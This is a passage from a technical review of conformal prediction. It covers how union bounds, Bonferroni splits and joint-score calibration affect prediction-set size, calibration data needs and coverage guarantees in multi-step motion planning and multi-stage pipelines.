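Both patterns average 1.5 misses per run. In pattern A, the misses fall in 73% of runs, so the cluster size (the average number of misses in a run that has any) is 2.05. In pattern B it is 1.56. The tree bound subtracts two of the pairwise overlaps, giving 1.5 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.96. This equals the true risk in pattern B, so the bound can't be improved without information about triples. Subtracting all three pairwise overlaps gives 0.69, which is below the true risk in both patterns.

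The product rule gives 87.5% in this example, but the risk in pattern B is higher. This happens even though each pair of sets misses together in 27% of runs, slightly more than the 25% expected if the sets were independent. Positive correlations between all pairs of modules therefore do not show that the product rule is safe.

Miss rates of 50% exaggerate the problem for a short chain. If three modules each miss 5% of the time and each pair misses together 1% of the time, the chance of any miss must lie between 12% and 13%. The range widens with the number of sets. In the earlier example of 20 steps at 0.0025, suppose each pair of steps misses together in 0.1% of runs. The risk is 3.1% if 0.1% of runs miss at all 20 steps and another 3% miss once. It is 0.58% if 0.25% of runs miss at exactly eight steps and 0.33% at exactly nine, with the misses spread evenly over the run. Pairwise data can't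 distinguish these cases, although one is more than five times as risky as the other.

### Overlap between two stages

Li measured the overlap in the two-stage intrusion detector described earlier. The single-author preprint, from August 2026, covers two datasets and six models. Its experiments include only a two-stage chain, so its results for longer chains are purely mathematical.

Li measured the correlation between the two stages' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and, for equal miss rates, 1 if they always coincide. The average was 0.78 in the first version, where the second stage translated the traffic category into an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. Every category had exactly one entry, so the second label added no information to the first in any of the 20,958 cases checked. After Li replaced the translation with a choice among four attack variants, the average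 correlation fell to 0.30.

If two stages each miss 5% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.30, both miss in about 1.7% of cases. The chance of at least one miss is then 8.3%, compared with a sum of 10%. The inflated correlation would have given 6.0%. With two stages, the chance of at least one miss can't fall below half the sum, however strongly the misses cluster.

The average of 0.30 also combines datasets with very different results, and clustering does not explain all of the gap between the sum and the true risk. The figures below are averages over the six models on each dataset, with a budget of 5% per stage.

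| | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Sum of allowed miss rates | 10% | 10% |
| Sum of observed miss rates | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Observed chance of any miss | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Cluster size | 1.03 | 1.41 |

On CIC-IDS-2018, the sum almost equals the observed risk. On RT-IoT2022, it is twice the observed risk, partly because the stages miss less often than their own bounds allow and partly because misses cluster. The first effect is slightly larger.

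To find out why misses cluster, Li compared three ways of pairing the two stages on RT-IoT2022. The correlation between the stages' misses was 0.513 when the same model handled both stages and 0.509 when different models did. It fell to 0.006 when Li shuffled the cases so that the two stages no longer processed the same traffic. Some cases are evidently hard for every model, so using different models for the two stages would not remove the overlap.

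Clustered misses lower the risk only in a system that fails when any part misses, but they raise it in a system with a backup, which fails only when both parts miss. If each part misses 5% of the time and the correlation between their misses is 0.30, both miss 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often as if they were independent.

### Proving that the risk is lower

An observed overlap is only an estimate, so a team needs an audit to lower the guaranteed figure. In an audit, the team runs the finished chain on new cases with known truth, none of them from the calibration set, and computes confidence limits from the results. Li compared two kinds of audit.

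- In a direct audit, the team counts the cases in which any stage missed and computes an upper confidence limit on that rate. This requires seeing both stages' results on the same cases.
- In a modular audit, the team computes an upper limit for each stage's miss rate and a lower limit for the overlap, adds the upper limits and subtracts the lower one. For more than two stages, it subtracts the lower limits along a spanning tree.

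With 3,500 audit cases on one dataset and 1,376 on the other, the direct audit gave an average limit of 8.6%, 13.7% tighter than the union bound's 10%. The modular audit gave 9.9%, only 0.6% tighter. Its two upper limits added up to 10.6% because each includes its own margin for sampling error, and subtracting the proven overlap of 0.7% brought the total just below 10%.

The 13.7% reflects more than clustering, because the direct audit measures the total failure rate and so also benefits from stages that miss less often than allowed. The 10% also holds only on average over calibration sets, while the audit covers the deployed chain. The limit was below 10% for all six models on RT-IoT2022 but for only one of six on CIC-IDS-2018, where the misses hardly overlapped.

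A direct audit may need many cases to improve on the union bound. In an earlier attempt with 397 and 109 cases, the direct audit gave a limit of 12.4%, worse than the union bound. The limit from a small audit includes a large allowance for chance variation, which can hide a real gain.

Li derives how many cases a modular audit needs to show any overlap between the two stages' misses. If both stages miss together with probability q, then n cases contain no joint miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and without a joint miss the lower limit on the overlap is zero. Seeing at least one joint miss with 95% probability takes about 3/q cases, which was between 102 and 2,966 for the 12 configurations. A better statistical method can't reduce this number much, because any method that wrongly reports an overlap at most 5% of the time and detects a real one 95% of the time needs at least about 2.3/q cases.

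Getting a bound below the original budget is a different and often harder task. The number of cases needed grows as 1/γ², where γ is the margin between the budget and the true risk. With a budget of 10% and a true risk of 7.3%, the average in Li's experiments, a direct audit needs roughly 1,200 cases to succeed 95% of the time.

The modular audit needs especially many runs when it covers time steps. In the example of the car that replans twice a second, each step misses once in 1,200 runs, and three quarters of these misses continue to the next step. A given pair of consecutive steps therefore both miss in about 0.06% of runs, and proving that they overlap takes about 4,800 recorded runs. A miss occurs somewhere in 1.25% of this car's runs, so a direct audit needs only about 210 runs to prove, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. The spanning tree is therefore useful mainly when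 a noise model provides the overlaps or when nobody can observe all the modules on the same runs.

An audit also applies only to the chain as audited. If the team uses the proven gain to raise the miss rates and shrink the sets, the overlaps change too, and the chain needs a new audit.

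## How a divided budget enlarges the sets and the data needed

A designer who cannot prove that misses overlap has to divide the miss budget among all the events. Each prediction set is then allowed a smaller miss rate, so its threshold moves further into the tail of the nonconformity scores, where scores are large and rare. The sets grow, and the designer needs more calibration data to get a finite threshold.

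### Thresholds further into the tail

How much a set grows depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The table below divides a total miss rate of 5% equally among K events and gives the exact threshold for three kinds of score. The first is the size of a normally distributed error, in standard deviations. The second follows an exponential distribution with scale 1. The third follows a power law, in which a score exceeds q with probability 1/q³ for any q above 1, so very large errors are much more common than in the other two cases.

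| Events | Miss rate per event | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 3.02 | 5.99 | 7.37 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.48 | 7.60 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.06 | 9.90 | 27.1 |

The columns have different units, so only the growth within a column matters. From 1 to 1,000 events, the normal threshold about doubles, the exponential one more than triples and the power-law one grows tenfold. The exponential threshold is ln(K/α), so every tenfold increase in K adds 2.3. The power-law threshold is (K/α)^(1/3), so it grows as the cube root of K. With a tail of 1/q², it would grow as the square root of K, or about 32-fold for 1,000 events.

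If errors are normal, going from 1 event to 20 raises the threshold more than going from 20 to 1,000. For positions on a map, the area of the disc grows faster than its radius. If the errors in both directions are normal with the same spread, the area is proportional to ln(K/α), so it doubles between 1 event and 20. Under the power law, the area is 100 times as large at 1,000 events as at 1.

Real errors often have more than one cause. Suppose a motion predictor is usually within a metre, but in 1% of cases the tracker has confused two pedestrians and the forecast is several metres off. A prediction disc with a 5% miss rate can leave these cases out. If the 5% is divided equally among more than five events, each miss rate falls below 1%, so the disc must cover some of these cases and its radius jumps from under a metre to several metres.

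Physical limits can cap the size of a prediction set. If a pedestrian can't move more than 1.5 metres before the next plan, a disc of that radius around her current position never misses. A designer whose conformal disc would be larger than this is better off using the fixed disc and giving the conformal disc's share of the miscoverage budget to other sets. This works only if the car has her current position right, which it doesn't when the tracker has matched her to the wrong person.

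### How many calibration cases a split needs

With n calibration cases, a finite threshold needs a miss rate of at least 1/(n + 1). Setting α/K, the share of each event, equal to this minimum gives the smallest usable calibration set:

n ≥ K/α − 1.

*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) derives the same condition for unequal shares, where an event with miss rate ε needs n ≥ (1 − ε)/ε. The smallest share therefore determines how much data the whole system needs, and no split needs fewer cases than the equal one.

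Lindemann and colleagues had 1,500 calibration runs for their CARLA intersection and a miscoverage budget of 5%, which give the following threshold for each event.

| Events | Threshold among the 1,500 scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75th largest |
| 10 | 7th largest |
| 30 | 2nd largest |
| 60 | Largest |
| 75 | Largest |
| 76 or more | Infinite |

With 1,499 calibration scores and a total miscoverage budget of 0.05 split evenly, the sets are finite for up to 75 events, because 75/0.05 − 1 = 1,499, and infinite from 76 events on. The threshold is the largest calibration score for every split from 38 to 75 events, so the sets don't grow over that range.

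As runs get longer, the total recording time grows faster than the number of runs needed, because each run also takes longer to record. Covering 30-second runs with 60 steps takes 1,199 runs, or about 10 hours of recording. Covering five-minute runs with 600 steps takes 11,999 runs, or about 1,000 hours, which is 100 times the recording for ten times the duration. This limited Lindemann and colleagues even in simulation, because CARLA produced their runs in real time.

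The same runs can serve every step, because the union bound allows the misses to depend on one another. Using fresh runs for each of 60 steps would take about 72,000 runs instead of 1,199. Splitting the runs by situation, for example into day and night, also raises the requirement, because each group needs K/α − 1 cases of its own. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026), which calibrates separate groups for robots that touch their surroundings, reports that some ways of grouping left few cases per group and gave volatile thresholds.

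*What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to gene editing, where short RNA sequences called guides direct the editing tool to its target. To certify one guide from a pool of 2,000 at an error rate of 10%, a laboratory needs 19,999 guides with known results, but the public dataset has ten. The paper's method instead limits the expected share of wrong guides among the accepted ones, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any error. This helps only if many guides succeed at once. With ten calibration cases, the method can't accept any guide unless at least 1,819 of the 2,000 score better than all ten.

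### What software returns below the limit

A team that divides its budget too finely may not notice that it has too few calibration cases. Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, tested public functions in ten conformal prediction libraries with eight calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, which requires at least nine cases. Of 14 ways to request a threshold, six stopped with an error, three returned infinity with a warning, and five returned a finite threshold without warning.

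The finite number is usually the largest calibration score, which has an average miss rate of 1/(n + 1) regardless of the rate the user requested. If a team with 1,500 calibration runs divides a total miss rate of 5% among 1,000 events and uses this number for each one, the events' miss rates add up to 67% instead of 5%.

Lalakiya found that the forecasting library statsforecast calibrates on two past periods by default. Two scores can support coverage of at most two thirds, but the library still returned finite intervals when 90% was requested. On 250 real monthly series, these intervals contained the true value 58.4% of the time. A function in another library, sktime, applies the Bonferroni split over a forecast horizon. It returned finite intervals in 7 of 14 test settings that had too few cases for the split.

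Small errors in choosing the rank also matter more after a split. Choosing one rank too low raises the average miss rate by 1/(n + 1). For a single event at 5% with 1,500 runs, the rate rises only from 75/1,501 to 76/1,501. With the budget split across 60 events, the threshold should be the largest score, and using the second largest doubles every miss rate in the sum.

An ordinary quantile function produces a larger error. The default in numpy, a widely used Python numerical library, interpolates between scores and does not correct for the new case. For n = 1,500 and a miss rate of 5%/60, Lalakiya's formula for this default puts the threshold between the third-largest and second-largest scores. The average miss rate per step is then between 2/1,501 and 3/1,501, and the rates for 60 steps add up to between 8% and 12% instead of 5%.

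### Thresholds that depend on one or two runs

When the threshold is the largest score, a single run determines it. The coverage guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets, but another team with 1,500 runs from the same crossing could get a very different radius. For the same three score types as before, the next table gives the range that contains the threshold for the middle 80% of possible calibration sets.

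| Score type | 1 event (75th largest) | 60 events (largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.90 to 2.02 | 3.17 to 3.98 |
| Exponential | 2.86 to 3.15 | 6.48 to 9.56 |
| Power law | 2.59 to 2.86 | 8.7 to 24.2 |

For one event, 75 runs lie at or above the threshold, so a few unusual runs barely move it. For 60 events under the power law, two equally careful teams can get radii that differ by a factor of almost three, and the team with the smaller radius has a higher true miss rate than it assumes. When the threshold is the largest score, a step's true miss rate V satisfies P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it exceeds its share of one in 1,200 for 29% of calibration sets and is more than twice that share for 8%.

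The team with the large radius may find that the tracker confused two pedestrians in the run that set the threshold, and want to delete that run. If such confusions also occur on the road, deleting the run breaks exchangeability, and the discs no longer cover pedestrians at the guaranteed rate. Deletion is safe only if the cause can't recur on the road, as with a broken sensor that the car would detect before setting off.

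A statistical model of the tail can replace the missing data. Lalakiya cites work by Pasche and colleagues that uses extreme-value statistics to get informative intervals from too few calibration cases. This requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose the 5% threshold is 0.6 metres and the team has to extrapolate to the threshold needed when that 5% is split across 1,000 events. That threshold is 1.2 metres for a normal tail, 2.0 metres for an exponential one and 6 metres for the power law. These tails are hard to tell apart with few large errors, although a team with 1,500 runs would probably notice the power law.

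### From wider margins to no path

Larger discs first make a planner take detours. Suppose a delivery robot has to keep 0.5 metres from each of two pedestrians whose predicted positions are 4 metres apart. If we treat the robot as a point, it can pass between them only if each disc's radius is at most 1.5 metres. If the radius for a single event is 0.6 metres, the radius after a split is as follows.

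| Events | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 20 | 0.93 m | 1.20 m | 1.63 m |
| 100 | 1.07 m | 1.52 m | 2.78 m |
| 1,000 | 1.24 m | 1.98 m | 6.00 m |

The gap closes by 20 events with power-law errors and by 100 with exponential errors. With normal errors, it stays open throughout. Once the gap closes, the robot has to go around the pedestrians, and if there are walls on both sides it has no path.

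Yang, Lee and Han prove that enlarging the discs can never shorten the time to the goal. Any path that keeps the larger margins also keeps the smaller ones, so enlarging the discs can only remove paths the planner could choose. If no paths remain, the arrival time is infinite.

Vu and Nguyen point out that an obstacle's enlarged region can approach a robot that plans to stand still, because the discs that make up the region grow with the look-ahead time. Dividing their 10% miss rate among the 25 look-ahead steps would have increased the radius at two and a half seconds from 61 centimetres to about 94 if the errors were normal in both directions, or to 146 if they were exponential. The smaller figure is more plausible, because the simulation caps the obstacles' speed and so rules out very large errors. Another 60 centimetres allows for the obstacle's size, the robot's size and the robot's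 tracking error.

The fixed plan in the CARLA experiment is the clearest documented case of a planner failing to find a path. Lindemann and colleagues attribute this to the long horizon, which enlarges the discs because forecasts 30 seconds ahead are poor and because each disc gets a small share of the budget. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but a histogram in the paper isolates the second for forecasts of 2.5 and 4 seconds, where the radius rises with the number of steps that share the budget.

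Lindemann and colleagues note that a longer look-ahead may lead to worse paths because it includes less accurate forecasts, but one that is too short can leave the planner without a solution at a later step.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, measured how often a planner succeeds as the miss rate falls. Their discs cover the difference between the planned path and the path a robot actually follows, so they enlarge each obstacle and shrink the goal region by the disc's radius. They tested a simulated car and quadrotor on 100 random maps, each 25 units wide with five round obstacles, and raised the required coverage from 30% to 90%.

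The planner found a path less often as the required coverage rose and as the car's model became less accurate, a decline Natraj and colleagues describe as moderate. The plans it did find were more reliable. The quadrotor completed about 80% of them at a required coverage of 30% and all of them at 90%. On the same maps, it completed about 55% of the plans from a planner that ignored the model's errors.

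These results provide little evidence about a finely divided budget. The method uses one score per path, so it does not split the budget, and the lowest miss rate in the test was 10%. Dividing 10% among 60 steps would give each step 0.17% and require at least 599 calibration maps, while the team had 100 for each system. The goal was a circle with a radius of 5 units, so it would vanish if the conformal radius reached 5. A failed search does not prove that there was no path, because the planner stopped after a fixed number of attempts.

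Solver failures during a run can cause collisions. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) reports tests with another agent that either kept straight or turned left. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of trials. A chance-constrained planner reduced this to 10%, but its solver found no solution in 14.2% of planning cycles. In those cycles the planner repeated its last permissible control input, which led to collisions. Only 58% of its collision-free trials reached the goal. In the rest the vehicle froze, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. These figures come from a single comparison, so they show how common the problem can be but not how it grows with the number of steps.

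Designers therefore rarely let the planner fail. *KEPT* (2026), a paper on navigation in enclosed spaces, reports that when the enlarged regions close a route, some planners lower the confidence level until a path appears, while others relax the constraints or turn them into a penalty. In each case, the set that the robot avoids is no longer the one the team calibrated. Lowering the confidence level after seeing the scene also makes the nominal miss rates too low, as in the earlier example of crowded and open scenes.

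*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) reports how often the set of safe decisions is empty in a simulated collision-avoidance task with heavy-tailed errors and obstacles that occasionally make lane-sized excursions. The comparison leaves out one baseline method because its set was always empty. Such a method never causes a collision, so it would rank first in a table that listed only violation rates.

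### When the set fills with labels

For a classifier, a smaller miss rate enlarges the prediction sets by adding labels rather than by increasing a radius. A common nonconformity score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. With this score, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is above a cut-off, and a smaller miss rate lowers the cut-off.

Suppose that, for small p, the model gives the true label a probability below p in a fraction p/4 of cases. A 5% miss rate then puts the cut-off at 0.20. Now suppose the detector gives an object these probabilities: pedestrian 0.93, cyclist 0.05, person with a pushchair 0.012, scooter rider 0.006, animal 0.0015 and other 0.0005.

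| Events | Cut-off | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 6 |

The model's confidence is 93% in every row. At 1,000 events the set contains every label, so it gives the planner no information. If a program merges the sets of three modules and each set grows from one label to three, the merged list can grow from 1 combination to 27.

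A system that acts only when the prediction set has a single label must otherwise defer by asking a person, slowing down or choosing an action that is safe for every label in the set. The last option sacrifices little performance if a car would brake for both a cyclist and a pedestrian, but it fails if the labels require opposite actions.

If the set has more than one label at 10% of steps, the system defers six times on average in a 60-step run, regardless of how the deferrals cluster. With fewer than K/α − 1 calibration cases, the cut-off falls to zero, so the set contains every label for every input and the system defers at every step.

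## Calibrating one score for a whole run

A team that has recordings of complete runs can reduce each run to a single number, the joint score, and calibrate that number once at the full miss rate α instead of dividing its miss budget.

### One number per run

Let e₁, …, e_K be the nonconformity scores of the K sets in a run, across all its steps and modules. Before calibrating, the team fixes a positive scale sᵢ for each set, such as that module's typical error at that step on the training data. The joint score is the largest scaled error in the run:

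R = max(e₁/s₁, …, e_K/s_K).

The team computes R for n recorded runs and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value as the threshold q. In a new run, the i-th prediction set contains every value whose score is at most q × sᵢ.

The largest of K numbers is at most q exactly when all of them are, so "R is at most q" and "no set misses" are the same event. The team computes every joint score by the same formula, so if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded runs, its joint score is exchangeable with theirs. The ranking argument then gives joint coverage of at least 1 − α. The proof does not add up the probabilities of individual misses, and the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way.

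If no scores are tied, joint coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the share of runs with a miss stays close to α. Under the Bonferroni split, that share can be anywhere from α/K to α.

For the car with three modules and 60 steps, dividing a 5% miscoverage budget equally among the 180 sets requires at least 3,599 calibration runs for finite thresholds. The joint score requires only 19 runs.

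The joint score shrinks the sets more when misses cluster in the same runs. It keeps the chance of any miss in a run near α, so runs average about α × (cluster size) misses, where cluster size is the average number of misses in runs that have at least one. If the misses fall evenly on the K sets, each set can miss about α × (cluster size)/K of the time, compared with α/K under the Bonferroni split. For 60 steps, α = 5% and a cluster size of 4, that is 0.33% instead of 0.083%. If no run has more than one miss, the joint score gives no gain.

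### Why each error needs a scale

Without scales, the module or step with the largest errors determines the threshold for all the others. The table gives the two widths and their sum for the earlier pair of modules, which have exponential scores with scales 1 and 4, at a total miss rate of 10% and assuming plenty of calibration data.

| Method | Independent errors | Errors always in proportion |
|---|---|---|
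| Equal Bonferroni split | 3.00 + 11.98 = 14.98 | 3.00 + 11.98 = 14.98 |
| Joint score without scales | 9.21 + 9.21 = 18.43 | 9.21 + 9.21 = 18.42 |
| Joint score with scales 1 and 4 | 2.97 + 11.88 = 14.85 | 2.30 + 9.21 = 11.51 |

Without scales, the more accurate module gets a set three times as wide as it needs, and the total width is larger than under the union bound. With scales, the joint score hardly improves on the split when the errors are independent, but it reduces the total width by 23% when they rise and fall together.

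The scales also determine how the modules share the risk, as an uneven split does. With independent errors, scales of 1 and about 2.6 reduce the total to 13.9, slightly below the 14.0 of the best uneven split. As with a split, the team has to choose the scales on data it does not use for calibration.

### Choosing the scales by optimisation

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues introduced the joint score for forecasts over time in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series Using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2024). They multiply the error at each step by a weight, the inverse of a scale, and require the weights to sum to one. They choose the weights that minimize the threshold q on a set-aside batch of runs, then fix those weights and calibrate q on the remaining runs.

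The search is awkward because a maximum and a quantile both have kinks. Cleaveland and colleagues rewrite them as linear constraints plus pairs of quantities in which at least one must be zero, which gives a linear complementarity program. An exact version also uses yes-or-no variables to mark which step has the largest error, but they prove that the program reaches the same optimum without these variables. On the pedestrian data below, dropping the variables reduced the average solving time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds.

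Minimising q does not always make the sets small. The radius at each step is q divided by the weight, so the reciprocals of the radii add up to 1/q. Minimising q maximises this sum, which tends to shrink the sets that are already small. For the two modules above with independent errors, it gives widths of about 2.4 and 21, much worse than an equal split. With proportional errors, it gives 2.30 and 9.21, the same as scales of 1 and 4. Errors at neighbouring steps usually move together, which favours minimising q, but a designer can instead choose weights that minimise total width or planning cost on the set-aside runs. The guarantee holds for any weights fixed before calibration.

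Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on two simulators with a target miss rate of 5%, repeating each test 100 times. Both forecasts spanned 2.5 seconds. One predicted a pedestrian's position over 20 steps, using 646 calibration runs, 50 of them to choose the weights. The other predicted an F16 fighter jet's altitude over 25 steps, using 1,000 calibration runs. The joint score covered the whole forecast in 95.6% of pedestrian runs and 95.3% of jet runs. The Bonferroni split covered 99.5% and 99.3%, so its discs were larger than necessary.

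These figures also give a rough estimate of how many misses occur together in a run. If the split used all 646 pedestrian runs, each step's threshold was the largest error, with an average miss rate of 1/647. Over 20 steps, that is an average of 0.031 misses per run. Since 0.55% of runs had a miss, those runs had about six misses each on average. The same calculation for the jet gives about seven.

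The joint score shrank the sets more for the pedestrians than for the jet, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors. For the jet, setting aside 400 runs for the weights instead of 100 made the sets slightly smaller, but it raised the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

### Learning how the steps depend on each other

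*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) instead models the dependence between steps. A copula is a function that takes a coverage level for each step and returns the probability that all steps are covered. If the steps are independent, this probability is the product of the levels. The union bound gives a lower limit on every copula.

The method divides the calibration runs into two batches. It uses the first batch to estimate how errors are distributed at each step, so that it can convert any error into a level between 0 and 1. In the second batch, it counts the runs in which the error's level at every step stays below the level proposed for that step, and searches for the lowest proposed levels that still cover a share 1 − α of the runs. It then uses the first batch to convert these levels back into radii.

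*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) needs only one batch. It starts with a table that has one row per calibration case and one column per prediction, and proceeds as follows.

1. Replace each error by its rank within its column.
2. Take the largest rank in each row.
3. Apply the conformal rank formula to these largest ranks, which gives a single rank r.
4. In every column, use the r-th smallest error as the threshold.

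Ranks have no units, so the method needs no scales. Timans and colleagues relate it to tests that Westfall and Young published in 1993, which compare each result with the largest one in resampled data. They point out that earlier conformal work used the plain maximum without recognising the connection.

### Measured sizes against the Bonferroni split

The next table collects the published comparisons. Its last column gives set size as a percentage of the size under the Bonferroni split, measured by area or volume for Sun and Yu and by interval width for Timans and colleagues. Cleaveland and colleagues show sizes only in graphs, where their sets are clearly smaller than those from the Bonferroni split.

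| Source and data | Sets combined | Target | Coverage, split | Coverage, joint method | Size against split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaveland and colleagues: pedestrians | 20 steps | 95% | 99.5% | 95.6% | graph only |
| Cleaveland and colleagues: F16 altitude | 25 steps | 95% | 99.3% | 95.3% | graph only |
| Sun and Yu: particles, low noise | 25 steps | 90% | 97.3% | 91.3% | 55% |
| Sun and Yu: particles, high noise | 25 steps | 90% | 94.5% | 90.6% | 91% |
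| Sun and Yu: simulated drone | 10 steps | 90% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 53% |
| Sun and Yu: daily COVID-19 cases | 50 steps | 90% | 95.4% | 90.5% | 67% |
| Sun and Yu: recorded car paths | 30 steps | 90% | 98.8% | 90.2% | 32% |
| Timans and colleagues: website traffic | 3 outputs | 90% | 95% | 91% | 69% |
| Timans and colleagues: river flow | 8 outputs | 90% | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Timans and colleagues: product prices | 16 outputs | 90% | 96% | 90% | 71% |

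The car paths are real recordings from Argoverse, a collection of driving data, and cover three seconds at ten steps per second. Sun and Yu describe their regions on this data as 40% sharper but report an area 68% smaller. These roughly agree if "sharper" refers to the radius, which shrinks by about 43% when the area shrinks by 68%. On the particle data, they report a reduction that grows from 30% at 20 steps to more than 50% at 25, but their main results for 25 steps show 45% with low noise and only 9% with high noise.

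The COVID-19 comparison is not quite fair to either method. It used 100 calibration series, but a Bonferroni split of 10% miscoverage across 50 steps needs at least 499 to give finite intervals. The finite Bonferroni intervals in the test therefore can't have had the promised guarantee. The copula method had to divide the same 100 series into two batches, and its coverage fell below 90% in one of three trials.

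On the website data, the plain maximum, which uses no scales, gave intervals with an average width of 53.8, compared with 46.7 for the Bonferroni split and 32.3 for max-rank. Timans and colleagues also tested the four edges of boxes around objects in driving images, and max-rank again gave the narrowest intervals. None of their tests involved time steps.

### When learned thresholds cover too little

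Sun and Yu's claim that any levels passing their test give valid coverage is too strong, and so is Timans and colleagues' claim of valid coverage for max-rank. Suppose a run has two steps with independent errors, the target is 90%, and nine runs are available for the final calibration. The rank formula then requires all nine runs to lie within the thresholds. The smallest thresholds that achieve this are the largest of the nine errors at each step. A new run exceeds each threshold with probability 1/10, so it stays within both only 81% of the time.

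Fitting two thresholds to the same nine runs causes the lost coverage. The largest errors at the two steps often come from different runs, so each of those runs sets one threshold. A joint score with fixed scales takes both thresholds from the one run with the largest scaled error and keeps the 90% coverage.

The shortfall shrinks as the calibration set grows. In simulations by Timans and colleagues, max-rank roughly held its target with at least 100 cases per prediction when errors were uncorrelated, and with fewer when they were correlated. For 60 uncorrelated steps, that means 6,000 runs, five times as many as the Bonferroni split needs for finite discs at a total of 5%. A team can remove the shortfall by computing the ranks against a separate batch of runs. The largest rank in a run is then an ordinary joint score, so the exact proof applies.

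### Joint scores in current planners

Two motion planners from 2026 use a joint score. One is the constraint-tightening planner of Natraj and colleagues described earlier.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) applies the joint score to a vehicle that parks from camera images. A neural network predicts compressed versions of future images for a proposed sequence of steering and speed commands, and a second network turns these predictions into positions and angles. The joint score of a calibration case is the largest error over all future time steps and all position and angle coordinates. Each error is first divided by a scale from the training data, so that a large error in metres doesn't hide a small but dangerous error in angle.

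The resulting sets form a tube around the predicted path. A safety filter keeps only the parts of a plan from which the vehicle could still stop with the whole tube inside the permitted area. In 288 simulated parking trials, the vehicle broke no constraint, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. It parked successfully in 84.4% of trials with a car, 82.3% with a tractor and trailer, and 99.0% in a photorealistic scene. Without the filter, the tractor and trailer succeeded in 60.4% of trials and broke a constraint in 34.4%. Kim and colleagues credit both the filter and the calibrated tube, but these figures include no comparison with a tube built from a Bonferroni split.

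Their guarantee covers one plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning. Two limits follow from this.

- The planner compares many candidate plans and picks one that looks good. Some plans look good because the prediction is wrong in their favour, so the chosen plan may miss more often than α. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once, and that it applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration cases.
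- If the vehicle replans, each new plan has its own tube, and the union bound has to add up the miss rates of all the plans.

A replanning car can avoid the second problem if the joint score covers the whole drive instead of one plan. For the pedestrian crossing, the score of a run is the largest scaled error among its 60 one-step-ahead forecasts. A single threshold then covers every disc the safety argument relies on, but this still requires assuming that the car does not change how pedestrians behave.

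### A language pipeline with doubtful results

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026), a single-author preprint, calibrates the largest of three scores, one from each language model in a chain. The first model finds names in a text, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns the name a type, such as person or organisation. The paper does not scale the scores before taking the largest, and it calibrates on 1,000 news sentences.

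At a miss rate of 10%, Kotte reports coverage of 96.4% for the joint score and 93.4% for the Bonferroni split, with the same average set size of 1.083, and presents this as an advantage. However, the theorem in the same paper puts coverage between 90% and 90.1% for 1,000 calibration cases. Many tied scores could explain the 96.4%, and the threshold was identical on all five random splits of the data, which is consistent with ties. If so, the extra coverage comes from the ties, not the method.

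At a miss rate of 20%, the joint score covered only 76.6%, although the theorem guarantees at least 80%. Kotte attributes this to the method being less suited to high miss rates, but the theorem holds at every rate if the data are exchangeable. The test sentences were probably harder than the calibration sentences. Thresholds for the first model alone, which should have covered 95% and 90% of test sentences, covered 90.6% and 86.0%. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them at random, average coverage rose to 95.0% and 90.2%. At a 20% miss rate, the first model's gap was small, so chance may also have contributed to the 76.6%.

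A more basic problem is that the scores measure how confident each model is in its own prediction, not how well the prediction fits the truth. A confidently wrong answer therefore counts as covered, and none of the coverage figures measures how often the pipeline was right.

The set sizes were not identical in every experiment. With 200 calibration sentences, the joint score produced sets averaging 1.12 labels with 93.4% coverage, while the split produced sets averaging 1.27 labels with 96.4% coverage. This pattern is expected, but with such scores it is weak evidence that the method works for language pipelines.

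### What a joint score requires

To calibrate a joint score, the team needs the errors of every module on the same runs. For a car, this means recordings labeled with the true boxes, identities and paths of all the pedestrians. If a run lacks labels for one module, the team can't use it to calibrate the joint score, but with a union bound they could still use it to calibrate the other modules.

The team also has to fix the longest run length in advance, as with a split over time steps. A threshold calibrated on 60 steps gives no guarantee for step 61. Sun and Yu tested reusing the calibration for the first seven days of a COVID-19 forecast on the next seven. Coverage fell to 88.2%, below the 90% target, while recalibrating for the later days gave 90.1%.

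When any module changes, the team has to recompute the joint score for every run. It can use stored sensor data if the updated module would not have changed how the car drove. Otherwise, it needs new recordings. With a union bound over merged sets, the team has to recalibrate only the changed module.

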